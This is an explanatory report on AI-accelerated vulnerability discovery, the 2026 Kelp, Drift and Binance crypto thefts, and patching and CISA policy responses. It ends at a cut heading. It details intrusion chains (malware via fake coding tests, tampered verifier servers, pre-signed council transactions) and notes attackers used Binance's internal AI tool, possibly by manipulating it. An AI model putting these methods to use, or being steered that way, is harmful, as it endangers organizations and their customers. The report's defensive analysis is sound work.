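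A timelock delays an upgrade for a set period, such as a week, before it takes effect. If a thief or a dishonest developer proposes a malicious upgrade, users have that week to notice and withdraw their funds. But repairs have to wait too, and if the corrected code is public during that time, an attacker can use it to find and exploit the flaw before the repair takes effect. AI that writes exploits within a day makes this delay much more dangerous.

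In the first week after Anthropic's announcement, a CoinDesk article carried by cryptonewz (2026) classed multisigs and timelocks as mere "friction", the kind of defense Anthropic had warned AI could weaken. This is only partly right, because AI can help an attacker steal keys or fool signers, but it can't shorten a seven-day timelock or reduce the number of signatures a multisig requires.

An emergency pause immediately stops some or all of a contract's functions. A team that discovers a flaw can use it to block attacks before publishing the repair and waiting out the delay. But a pause that covers withdrawals also prevents honest users from taking their money out. If it stops a borrower from adding collateral while prices fall, the borrower may lose the collateral when the contract reopens. Someone who steals the pause key could freeze the service repeatedly or demand money to stop.

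Emergency powers also bring back the trusted managers that DeFi was supposed to do without. In April, a council with emergency authority over the Arbitrum blockchain froze $71 million in attackers' funds. It then spent the rest of the month answering accusations that such networks aren't really decentralized (Chatwin, 2026, *The State of DeFi in April 2026*). A project can reduce this objection by giving the group that acts quickly only the power to pause, and by requiring a larger group's approval and a time delay for any code change.

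AI is worse at repairing contracts than at attacking them. Huang and colleagues accepted a patch only if it stopped the original theft and still allowed earlier legitimate transactions, and by that standard the best model succeeded 23.4% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9% of the thefts, but only 1.1% of its patches also kept the contract working for ordinary users. Many of its other patches blocked everyone, which on a live lending service could leave depositors unable to withdraw their money until someone upgraded the contract again.

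## Did the crypto thefts of 2026 bear out the warnings?

While DeFi executives debated Mythos Preview in April 2026, thieves took more money from crypto services than in any month since February 2025. On April 25, Yellow reported that DeFi had lost roughly $606 million in 12 thefts so far that month, and presented the losses as context for the industry's worries about the model. But the two thefts that accounted for almost all of that money depended on deceiving people, and both operations began before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

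### What the $606 million counts

The figure comes from DefiLlama, a website that tracks DeFi, and covers only the first 18 days of April, according to BeInCrypto's *April 2026 Becomes Worst Month for Crypto Hacks Since February 2025* (2026). Yellow repeated it a week later as if it were up to date. The Defiant's *DeFi Sets New Hack Record as April Logs 28 Exploits* (2026) reports that DefiLlama counted 28 thefts worth $635.2 million for the whole month. Thieves had taken $167 million in the previous three months combined.

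April had a record 28 thefts, up from the previous high of 15 in March, but it was only the sixth-worst month by value. Two thefts, from the services Kelp DAO and Drift, accounted for 91% of the money stolen. The other 26 averaged about $2.2 million each.

### How an attacker emptied Kelp's bridge

Kelp takes deposits of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and gives depositors a token called rsETH in return. A bridge built on software from LayerZero Labs lets them use rsETH on other blockchains. When someone sends rsETH back to Ethereum, a verifier outside the blockchain checks the transfer and signs a message confirming it. A contract on Ethereum then releases the same amount from a locked reserve.

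LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), to which the security companies CrowdStrike and Mandiant contributed, describes the theft step by step:

1. On March 6, an attacker tricked a LayerZero Labs developer into downloading a collection of code that contained malware. Within eight minutes, two malicious programs were on the developer's Mac. The company's security software didn't detect them.
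2. From March 30, the attacker explored the company's cloud systems using the developer's session keys, which show that a person has already logged in. LayerZero Labs required multi-factor authentication, but it doesn't stop someone who takes over a session after the login.
3. Between April 16 and 18, the attacker tampered with two servers that told the verifier what was happening on another blockchain. They gave false answers to the verifier and correct ones to the company's monitoring tools.
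4. At 16:30 UTC on April 18, the attacker flooded the outside servers that the verifier also consulted, which left it dependent on the two altered ones. At 17:35, the contract on Ethereum released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, for a transfer that had never happened.

The first security failure was on the developer's computer. The contract then worked as intended, because the verifier's signature was genuine even though it was based on false information. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) also reports that the attacker exploited no bug in the contracts. The company sells code verification, so it had no commercial reason to play down contract bugs.

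The attack would still have failed if Kelp had required a second, independent verifier to agree. According to LayerZero Labs, Kelp had required two verifiers before switching to one. The day after the theft, LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) called the loss "a direct consequence" of that choice. Kelp blamed the breach at LayerZero Labs (Miller, *Kelp DAO Attributes $292 Million rsETH Exploit to LayerZero Labs Breach*, 2026).

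Both explanations are correct but incomplete. In its first statement, LayerZero praised the security software on its devices and didn't mention the infected Mac, which investigators may not have found yet. The company had also been willing to serve as Kelp's only verifier, and it stopped doing that for anyone after the theft. Early reports that blamed a badly configured bridge therefore gave only part of the cause.

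The attacker apparently used stolen tokens as collateral on lending services. According to rsETH Dashboard, an unsigned online timeline, managers on the lending service Morpho closed their rsETH markets at 20:15, more than two and a half hours after the theft. But emergency measures stopped a second attempt to take 40,000 rsETH, worth about $95 million, according to a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *North Korea’s Lazarus APT stole $290M from Kelp DAO* (2026).

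CrowdStrike and Mandiant blame North Korea with high confidence, but have only medium confidence that the thieves belonged to TraderTraitor, the North Korean hacking group that the FBI blames for the Bybit theft in 2025. The opening summary of LayerZero Labs' report names the group without that qualification.

### Signatures in advance at Drift

Thieves stole from Drift, a DeFi service on the Solana blockchain, on April 1, six days before Anthropic's announcement. *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026) gave an early estimate of the loss, which later counts raised to about $285 million.

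Drift had a Security Council, whose members could jointly approve changes that ordinary users couldn't make. According to Halborn's *Month in Review* (2026), the attackers created a fake token and tricked council members into signing transactions in advance. The attackers later used those transactions to gain special powers, deposited the fake token as collateral and took out real assets against it.

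Requiring several signatures didn't protect Drift, because the attackers deceived enough of the signers. Parameter (2026) describes the theft as a six-month operation, which would put its start around October 2025. Halborn attributes it to the Lazarus Group, a broad name for North Korean state hackers, including TraderTraitor. The investigation company TRM Labs also links both large April thefts to North Korea.

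### Was AI involved in April?

Yellow's *Claude Mythos And Crypto* (2026) argues that the attacks Mythos Preview can carry out "map precisely onto" the break-ins that already cause most crypto losses. Both involve many steps, but at Drift the decisive step was persuading people to sign, and at Kelp the attacker first had to persuade a developer to download something. Neither step depended on finding a software flaw.

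A model like Mythos Preview might have helped more with the servers at LayerZero Labs, where the attacker altered running programs without setting off alarms. The attacker did this after Anthropic's announcement, so the dates alone don't rule the model out. But LayerZero Labs analyzes the recovered malware in detail in its report and doesn't mention any use of AI, and experienced state hackers could have done this without it.

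The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, makes the most direct claim of AI involvement. It states that North Korean groups used AI for deception, deepfakes and automated vulnerability scanning, and that this led to the breaches at Kelp, Drift and a third company, Zerion. An AI system wrote the entry from news coverage, and a notice on the page warns readers not to report it as the OECD's official view. For Kelp, the forensic report is much better evidence.

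North Korean hackers may well use AI for some of their preparation. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that security experts believe the hackers use it to research and deceive their targets. AI makes it easy to draft a convincing message or build a false professional history. This danger differs from the one that made Mythos Preview famous, and ordinary chatbots could provide that kind of help long before April.

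### Depositors reacted to Kelp

After the Kelp theft, the total value held in DeFi services fell 7% in 24 hours to $86 billion, according to The Block's *LayerZero says North Korea's Lazarus likely behind Kelp DAO exploit*. The drop of about $6.5 billion was roughly 22 times the amount stolen. Not all of it came from withdrawals, because the total is measured in dollars and also falls when token prices do.

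Depositors had good reason to worry about more than Kelp, because lenders that had accepted rsETH as collateral couldn't immediately know what it was worth. Kelp said that rsETH on Ethereum was still fully backed, but the stolen tokens came from the reserve behind rsETH on other blockchains.

Anthropic's announcement came 11 days before the theft, so it is a poor explanation for a one-day fall. Fear of AI might have made some depositors quicker to leave, but the total can't show why anyone withdrew.

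### The Binance theft

On October 29, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. That was nearly ten times the total stolen in April. This was not a DeFi theft, because Binance is a company that holds customers' money and transfers it for them.

Binance published its account on November 3. The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that manages the company's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. A person familiar with the incident said an advertisement had placed the malicious version above the real one in search results (*Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*, Reuters in The Straits Times, 2026). Binance found the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers knew the engineer's role and who else worked on the team.

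In September, they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the engineer got a message from a supposed project director at a company that didn't exist, went through several rounds of interviews and had a video call with the company's supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. The attacker at LayerZero Labs may have used the same trick, since the malicious code there had "candidate" in its name.

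On October 20, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. They took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five internet-connected wallets in four minutes, then took bitcoin and other currencies.

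Suspending customer withdrawals wasn't enough to stop the theft, because the attackers had also given themselves authorizations that Binance had no ready procedure for revoking. Its staff had to create one during the attack, and the last unauthorized transfer came nearly four hours after the first. By November 3, Binance reported that about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted, and it promised to cover customers' losses.

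The FBI blamed North Korea's TraderTraitor for the Binance theft, an accusation North Korea denies. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the thieves moved the money through thousands of seemingly automated transactions. An ordinary script can do that, so the automation isn't evidence of AI.

### The victim's own AI

Ori Segal, whose company Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, thinks the new element at Binance was the use of the victim's AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other steps, including the poisoned software, the fake recruiter and an overly broad permission, and says, "None of it required a model." That is right, but the attackers could still have used AI to write to the engineer or to prepare the fake company.

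Neither Constantin nor The Straits Times explains what the internal tool did. The attackers might have manipulated it into doing something its designers meant to forbid, or the tool might have had access to systems that the second engineer couldn't reach. Binance would need tighter limits on the tool's permissions in either case, but only manipulation would show a weakness specific to AI.

Segal advises engineers to run unfamiliar code on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterward. That could have contained the malware in the coding test. This is harder with a tool that an engineer needs for daily work, like the one that caused the June infection. Segal also wants companies to promise in advance not to punish employees who report a suspicious job interview, since reporting one means admitting that they were looking for another job.

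Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, reacted to the theft by saying that AI was making hacking "so much easier". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) treats this as blaming AI for the breach, but the quoted remark is about hacking in general. Roberts's *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (2026) is more cautious and expects AI to strengthen such attacks soon.

In April, Yellow had reported that Binance was among the companies asking Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A search for software flaws might have turned up the overly broad permission, but it wouldn't have stopped an engineer from running a coding test for a job.

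### Does infrastructure matter more than contract code?

The thefts support the narrower warning that Gauntlet's Paul Vijender gave in April, that the bigger risks lie in the people and systems around a smart contract. Kelp, Drift and Binance together lost about $6.9 billion, apparently without a bug in any contract. In each case, the attackers got a legitimate signing process to approve a fraudulent transaction.

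The pattern is older than Mythos Preview. Yellow attributes 53% of crypto's losses in 2025, or $2.12 billion, to failures of access control and 12.8% to contract bugs. But $2.12 billion is 64% of the $3.3 billion total that Yellow gives, so the figures probably come from different counts. On either calculation, access control failures account for far more of the losses than contract bugs.

A few very large thefts dominate these totals, however, and investigators blame North Korean hackers for most of them. TRM Labs estimated after April that North Korean groups were responsible for 76% of crypto hacking losses in 2026. The totals show where those hackers have made the most money, which is useful to a large exchange or bridge. But a small project with no staff for a fake recruiter to approach may still be at greater risk from a mistake in its code.

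The Kelp case is also hard to classify as a failure of either infrastructure or code. Kelp's reliance on one verifier was a setting recorded on the blockchain, where anyone could read it. An AI tool could check thousands of bridges for the same weakness without having to find a bug. Defenders could run that check too, and adding a verifier is much easier than rewriting a contract.

### Looking for a flaw that AI found

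None of these accounts traces a theft in 2026 to a contract flaw that AI found. The closest evidence is the failed, apparently AI-written exploits that Hypernative reported. A successful case would be hard to recognize, because a theft looks the same on the blockchain whether a person or a model found the flaw.

Small thefts may be better evidence of AI's effect than the largest losses, because cheaper searches for flaws should make small ones more common. April's record of 28 thefts fits that prediction, and Halborn counted only 14 that exceeded $1 million. But some of the smaller thefts may have involved stolen keys or deception, and one month is too short to establish a trend. To show that AI was responsible for a particular theft, investigators would probably need the thief's computer or an AI company's records of the thief's requests.

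## Can continuous remediation replace periodic patching?

Faster patching could stop many attacks, though not the largest crypto thefts of 2026, which depended on deceiving people. In its yearly study of data breaches, Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches in 2025 began with an attacker exploiting a vulnerability. This overtook stolen passwords as the most common starting point for the first time in the study's 19 years. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that most attacks use known flaws that the victim hasn't patched.

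### From inventory to retest

Periodic patching and continuous remediation involve the same six steps:

1. List the organization's computers, devices and software.
2. Find out which of them have flaws, by scanning them and reading suppliers' security notices.
3. Rank the flaws by how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do.
4. Test the patch on a spare system, or choose a compensating control if there is no patch.
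5. Install the patch, which often requires a restart.
6. Scan again to confirm that the flaw is gone, and check that the system still does its job.

Under periodic patching, each step follows a fixed schedule. A hospital that patches monthly might scan in the first week, rank flaws and test patches over the next two, and install everything on the last Sunday night. Doctors know when systems will be down, and one round of testing covers many patches. But a flaw announced the day after a scan isn't picked up until the next month's scan, so it can stay open for nearly two months.

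Under continuous remediation, work begins when a flaw is announced. Software compares each new notice with the inventory and shows which machines are affected, often on the same day. Staff test the patch without waiting for other patches and install it once it passes. They also rank old flaws again when something changes, such as when an exploit for one of them appears online.

In practice, continuous remediation and periodic patching overlap. Many organizations that patch monthly also install emergency fixes between cycles, and those that patch continuously still depend on when their suppliers release fixes. Microsoft, for example, releases most Windows fixes once a month.

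### The Cloud Security Alliance's briefing

Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), the emergency briefing that WaterISAC recommended to water companies in April, makes one of the fullest cases for replacing periodic patching with continuous remediation. Its writers, working with the Cloud Security Alliance and the SANS Institute, circulated a draft by mid-April and released the final version on May 1. They chose measures they believed would help most organizations, and even the final version labels its tables of risks and actions as drafts.

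The briefing lists 13 risks and rates five as critical: faster exploitation, defenders who don't use AI, poorly controlled AI agents inside the organization, slow responses to attacks, and outdated estimates of risk. Seven are rated high, including incomplete inventories, networks without internal barriers, and vulnerability management that only reacts to known flaws. The last, rated medium, is that hype and confusion will lead security teams to do nothing.

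It then sets out 11 priority actions, with dates for starting them:

- **This week:** have AI agents review the organization's own code, require security staff to use such agents, create a group that can approve new defenses quickly, prepare for continuous patching, and update risk estimates.
- **This month:** secure the AI agents, complete the inventory and shut down what nobody needs, and strengthen basic defenses.
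- **Within 90 days:** set up decoys that reveal intruders, and automate some responses to attacks.
- **Within six months:** start a permanent "VulnOps" team that looks for unknown flaws in all the organization's software and automates repairs.

"Prepare for Continuous Patching" gives organizations 45 days to build enough capacity to sort and install a possible surge in patches, but sets no target for how quickly to install each one. Full continuous remediation is the job of the VulnOps team, which the writers expect to take a year to establish. They admit that their timetable may be unrealistic for some organizations.

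The briefing gives inconsistent figures for how quickly attackers can now produce an exploit: "minutes" in one place, "hours" in another and less than a day in a third. According to its appendix, faster exploits have not yet caused a proportional rise in damage, because many of the worst recent incidents involved stolen logins, deception or compromised suppliers.

### Discovery outruns repair

Maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found when Anthropic announced the model. Later totals cover the open-source software that Anthropic scanned:

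| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, but the number waiting for a patch tripled between those months. The May figures come from Anthropic's Glasswing update and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post that quotes the company's public tally. The November figures come from the same tally (Anthropic, 2026) but also include flaws that other Claude models found.

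The 97 patches in May covered flaws of every severity, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's estimate of 6,202 serious flaws. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported by then. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most maintainers were still within the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

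The first reason no longer applied in November to flaws reported by May 22. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, about 60% of them would still have been open more than five months later. Unannounced fixes may account for some of them, but overload probably explains more.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company, counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. The tally's 629 is probably closer to the truth, because Anthropic withholds details from the ledger until a flaw's disclosure period ends, so the ledger may lag behind the repairs.

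In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) describes the 217 fixed flaws as less than 0.5% of everything found. The correct share is 0.57%, and the comparison is also unfair, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Poireault also says the 4,866 reported flaws are "almost 13%" of 5,276, when they are 92%. This error makes it look as if Anthropic withheld most of these flaws from maintainers.

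Outsiders still can't check most of the findings. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust it and that something about the data seemed "fishy". The ledger partly addresses this by including a hash for each secret flaw, a kind of fingerprint computed from the flaw's details. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company didn't change them. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

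Companies fix software faster when they own the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, its users patched more than 2,100 flaws with another Claude model. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these businesses fixing their own software, without going through volunteers and a disclosure process. Hospitals and utilities mostly run other companies' software, so they can't fix most of it this way.

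### How long installation takes

Once a patch exists, everyone who uses the software has to install it. Estimates of how long that takes vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

Verizon studied more than 13,000 organizations and found that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025. CyberScoop reports that the organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, down from 38%. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains the catalog, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used.

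Qualys, a security company that supplied some of Verizon's data, gives a much shorter median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it. The difference is probably because "fully patched" includes the slowest machines. A hospital with the same flaw on 500 laptops might fix a typical laptop in nine days but need 43 days to fix the last one. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) also reports that 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier. Companies were closing more flaws than ever and the median was still nine days, but they were falling behind as the number of cases grew nearly eightfold in four years.

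*Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the credit-rating company Moody's found a median patching time of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days for others. Moody's data ended in February 2026, so, like Verizon's, it can't show whether the warnings about Mythos Preview led anyone to patch faster.

In a study of 1,293 firms by the security company Detectify, 86% to 97% of unfixed serious flaws were more than 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). But this count excludes flaws that firms fix quickly, so a firm that fixed 99 of 100 flaws within a week and forgot the last one would eventually score 100%.

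Attackers can be much faster than any of these medians. According to Axios, Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of the 18 Firefox security patches it studied. It also wrote Windows exploits for roughly $2,000 each.

Past attackers usually took longer. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) reports a median of 272 days from publication to confirmed exploitation for 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalog. This probably overstates the delay because CISA only started the catalog in 2021, so a flaw that attackers first used in 2017 would appear unexploited until 2021.

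Heaton's figures still suggest that installing every patch matters more than installing patches faster. An organization that reliably installed every patch within 30 days would have been in time for about 70% of these flaws, compared with about 77% for one that did so within seven days. Another 13% reached the catalog on or before the day of publication, too early for almost any patching schedule. The advantage of weekly patching will grow if attackers start to work as fast as Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's tests.

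### Two days to an exploit

Suppose that an exploit for every flaw appears two days after the flaw and its patch become public. If an organization installs patches every T days and flaws become public at random times, the share it fixes too late is

(T − 2) / T

whenever T is more than two days. On a 30-day cycle, that is 28/30, or 93%. On a 7-day cycle it is 5/7, or 71%. With daily patching, no flaw waits more than a day, so none is late.

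These figures assume that patches need no testing. If each patch needs three days of tests before installation, the organization can't install any patch before the exploit appears, whatever schedule it follows. In the table below, exposure is the average time from the exploit's appearance to the patch's installation, counting flaws fixed in time as zero.

| Patching cycle | Late without testing | Exposure without testing | Late with three days of testing | Exposure with three days of testing |
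|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 93% | 13 days | 100% | 16 days |
| 7 days | 71% | 1.8 days | 100% | 4.5 days |
| 1 day | 0% | 0 days | 100% | 1.5 days |

Patching more often helps, since moving from monthly to weekly patching cuts the average exposure from 16 days to 4.5. But an organization that already patches daily would gain only about half a day by patching as soon as tests end. If it cut testing to one day instead, it would again install every patch before an exploit appeared. Anthropic advised network defenders to shorten both testing and deployment. Defenders could shorten testing by automating it or by trying each patch on a few less important machines first.

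### Equipment that can't stop

Three days of testing would be fast for control systems and medical devices, partly because the equipment runs all the time. A power plant that can update its controllers only during two planned outages a year in effect patches every 182 days. In the example above, it would fix about 99% of flaws too late, and patches would wait three months on average. A hospital can update an infusion pump between patients, but it needs a spare and someone to find each pump due for an update.

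The supplier often has to approve a patch too. A control system may run on Windows, but the supplier has to check that Microsoft's latest fix works with the control software. If a utility installs the fix without approval and the system fails, the supplier may refuse to help. The utility's own wait therefore begins when the supplier finishes its checks, which can be long after Microsoft releases the fix.

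Patches also take longer to test on safety-critical equipment than on office computers. To check a patch on a laptop, staff can open the usual programs and see if they work. Engineers who patch a turbine controller need to know that it will still shut down the turbine if the turbine spins too fast, and even a delay of a fraction of a second, which no one would notice on a laptop, could matter. A hospital has to know that a patched pump still delivers the right dose and sounds its alarm.

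For equipment that will never get another patch, continuous remediation can find and rank the flaws but can't fix them.

Almost any organization can take the early steps of continuous remediation, even if it has to wait to install patches. A utility can update its inventory daily, learn within hours that a controller has a flaw, and protect that controller until it can be patched at the next outage. The grid's patching rule already allows a written plan in place of an installed patch. The Cloud Security Alliance advises organizations to reconsider how much downtime they will accept. Four outages a year would halve the plant's average wait for a patch, but each outage costs money, and stopping and restarting a plant has risks.

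### What compensating controls miss

Until the patch arrives, or if it never does, an organization has to rely on compensating controls. Anthropic recommends basic defenses partly because they "improve security without depending on any single patch landing in time." Each leaves something open:

- **Segmentation** doesn't stop an attack that uses a permitted connection between two sections of the network. If a hospital's scanner has to accept messages from an image server, an intruder who takes over the server can attack the scanner. Segmentation also won't stop malware on a technician's laptop that someone plugs directly into the protected section.
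- **Restricted remote access** makes suppliers connect through one gateway, with multi-factor authentication and for a limited time. It doesn't stop someone who takes over a technician's session after the login, as the attacker at LayerZero Labs did with a developer's. The gateway may also have flaws of its own, and attackers can usually reach it from the internet.
- **Outbound filtering** stops a computer from contacting unapproved outside addresses. It blocked every public exploit for Log4j, a widely used logging tool, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Those exploits made the victim's server download the attacker's code. Filtering doesn't stop an attack that brings all its code with it or that aims only to crash the machine.
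- **Lists of approved programs** prevent unfamiliar software from running. They don't stop an intruder from misusing an approved program, such as the one operators use to open circuit breakers, and they may not stop an exploit that takes over a program already running.
- **Attack filters** sit in front of a vulnerable machine and discard messages that look like a known exploit. An attacker can alter the exploit to get past the filter, and a filter that is too strict may block a legitimate command. It is unlikely to recognize an attack on an unknown flaw.
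- **Monitoring and decoys** alert staff to an intruder, for example when someone opens a fake file that no employee has reason to touch. They don't prevent the break-in, and an alert at 3 a.m. is little use if nobody is on duty.

These controls work best together. Segmentation limits which machines an intruder can reach from the image server, and monitoring may reveal the attempt. But a long list of controls can be misleading, because one forgotten connection may bypass several of them. An organization should test its controls by trying to get past them, preferably on a copy of the equipment.

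### CISA's new directive

On June 10, CISA issued *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive that requires US civilian agencies to patch some flaws faster and leave others for later. It exempts national security systems and certain systems that the Department of War and the intelligence agencies operate.

Private hospitals and power companies don't have to follow the CISA directive, but the agency's acting director, Nick Anderson, "strongly encourages all partners to adopt similar actions", according to Inside Privacy. The directive doesn't directly bind federal contractors, but agencies must review their contracts with companies that run or support their systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

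The time allowed for each flaw depends on four questions:

- Can people reach the affected system from the public internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Would the exploit give the attacker partial or total control of the system?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every flaw with a CVE number, so an agency only has to work out whether its own system is exposed. The FreeBSD flaw in Anthropic's announcement would probably count as giving total control. The OpenBSD flaw could only crash a machine, so it would presumably count as partial.

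The directive sets time limits based on four questions with two possible answers each, which give 16 combinations. CISA (2026) says that in some cases agencies must also check whether an attacker got in before they installed the patch. A patch stops new attackers from using the flaw, but it doesn't remove one who is already inside.

Garrity notes that agencies have to meet these limits within 180 days of the directive, which means by December 7, 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for its matching rules to become mandatory. Under the directive, the limits are maximums, and agencies must fix each flaw as quickly as possible.

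This may not work as intended, because the catalog can't include a flaw until someone has been seen exploiting it, which makes it a poor guide to new flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance had warned in May that AI would make such lists less useful. CISA's other three questions reduce this problem, since an agency can answer them before any attack.

The questions also leave out what the system does. A computer that controls a dam's gates and one that prints parking permits could get the same deadline if both are off the internet and have the same flaw. An older CISA guide to this ranking method considered the effect on the particular organization. Agencies can fix the dam's computer sooner, but they aren't required to.

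Enforcement may be weak as well. Under CISA's 2021 directive, agencies had to report whether they had fixed the flaws in the catalog, but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Tenable, which sells vulnerability management software, expects the new rules to be a lot of work, especially for agencies that scan only periodically. CISA replies that agencies can save effort by postponing low-risk repairs. That is plausible, but it depends on the flaws being ranked correctly by risk.

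### The case for ranking

*What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) reports that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact group of known flaws. It advises defenders to consider how likely an exploit is, how exposed the system is and how far the damage could spread. The flaws Anthropic has found follow a similar pattern so far. VulnCheck has traced 442 CVE numbers to the company and knows of attacks on only two of them.

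Ranking flaws well can help more than fixing them faster. In a hypothetical case, a utility faces 1,000 flaws, of which attackers will use ten, and has time to fix 100. If it picks them at random, it will fix one of the ten on average, or two if it doubles its speed. If its ranking puts eight of the ten among the first 100, it will fix eight without working any faster.

A real ranking may do worse, because it relies on attackers' past behavior. They ignored many flaws because writing an exploit took scarce skill, but at $2,000 or less per exploit, some of those flaws will become worth using. The count of two attacks among 442 CVE numbers is also early, since many of the flaws became public only recently. Organizations should revise their rankings often and give less weight to how hard an exploit is to write.

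They also shouldn't wait for CISA to list a flaw. Abbasi found that the organizations with the best results started on dangerous flaws days or weeks before CISA listed them. Even so, the share of cases that companies fixed before the listing fell from 16.6% to 12.1% in 2025. Abbasi concludes that adding staff or tools can't close the gap without automated repair. Qualys sells such automation, and although its data show that past efforts didn't keep up, they don't show that automation would.

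### When the fix does the damage

Automation can also spread a mistake quickly. In July 2024, CrowdStrike automatically sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted hospitals and airlines. Testing each update on a few machines first would normally catch such a fault, but an organization can do this only if its supplier lets it delay the update.

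A common safeguard is to install a patch in stages. Patching software might update 1% of office laptops, monitor them for a few hours, continue to 10% and then the rest, and stop or reverse the process if machines start to fail. This works well for thousands of similar laptops, but a hospital with two scanners has too few to patch in this way, and a plant may not be able to restore a controller's old software without another shutdown.

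Updates can also be malicious, because attackers sometimes insert harmful code into popular open-source components. Some organizations therefore wait several days before installing any new version, hoping someone else will notice any harmful code first. The Cloud Security Alliance admits that this delay conflicts with its advice to patch faster, and leaves organizations to judge case by case. One reasonable compromise is to check the source of urgent security fixes and then install them at once, while still delaying routine updates.

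AI-written patches need particular care, since many of the AI repairs to smart contracts removed the flaw but broke something else.

### What maintainers reported in the fall

In October, Anthropic said it had used the model to find more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, and that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings." It launched a scanner that lets maintainers of open-source projects request a search of their code and sort through the results themselves.

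Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by November 6, according to Poireault. Of the 34 for which VulnCheck gives results, he had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet decided on nine. Someone had to examine every report, and none had turned out to be serious.

Garrity sees these results as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its reviewed findings are real. The two figures don't necessarily conflict. Outside experts checked the 6,376 findings behind the 94.2%, but apparently not the reports that curl's maintainers received. Years of audits have also left fewer serious flaws to find in curl than in most software.

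Another reason the 94.2% is a poor measure of useful findings is that Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. Garrity counted about 1,650 duplicates in the ledger, up from two in September. A duplicate may describe a real flaw, but the maintainer has to read it and gets nothing new to fix.

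## Who could use the model, and what did governments do?

Anthropic and the organizations it admitted to Project Glasswing chose which software Mythos Preview searched first. Hospitals, utilities and crypto companies had little say, and none were among the 12 launch partners named in Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. The partners were Anthropic itself; the large technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

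Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, but didn't name them. A few may have come from these sectors. In June, though, Anthropic wrote that power, water and health care "weren't well represented" in the first group. Companies that specialize in protecting infrastructure also seemed scarce, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*.

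### What outsiders got from their suppliers

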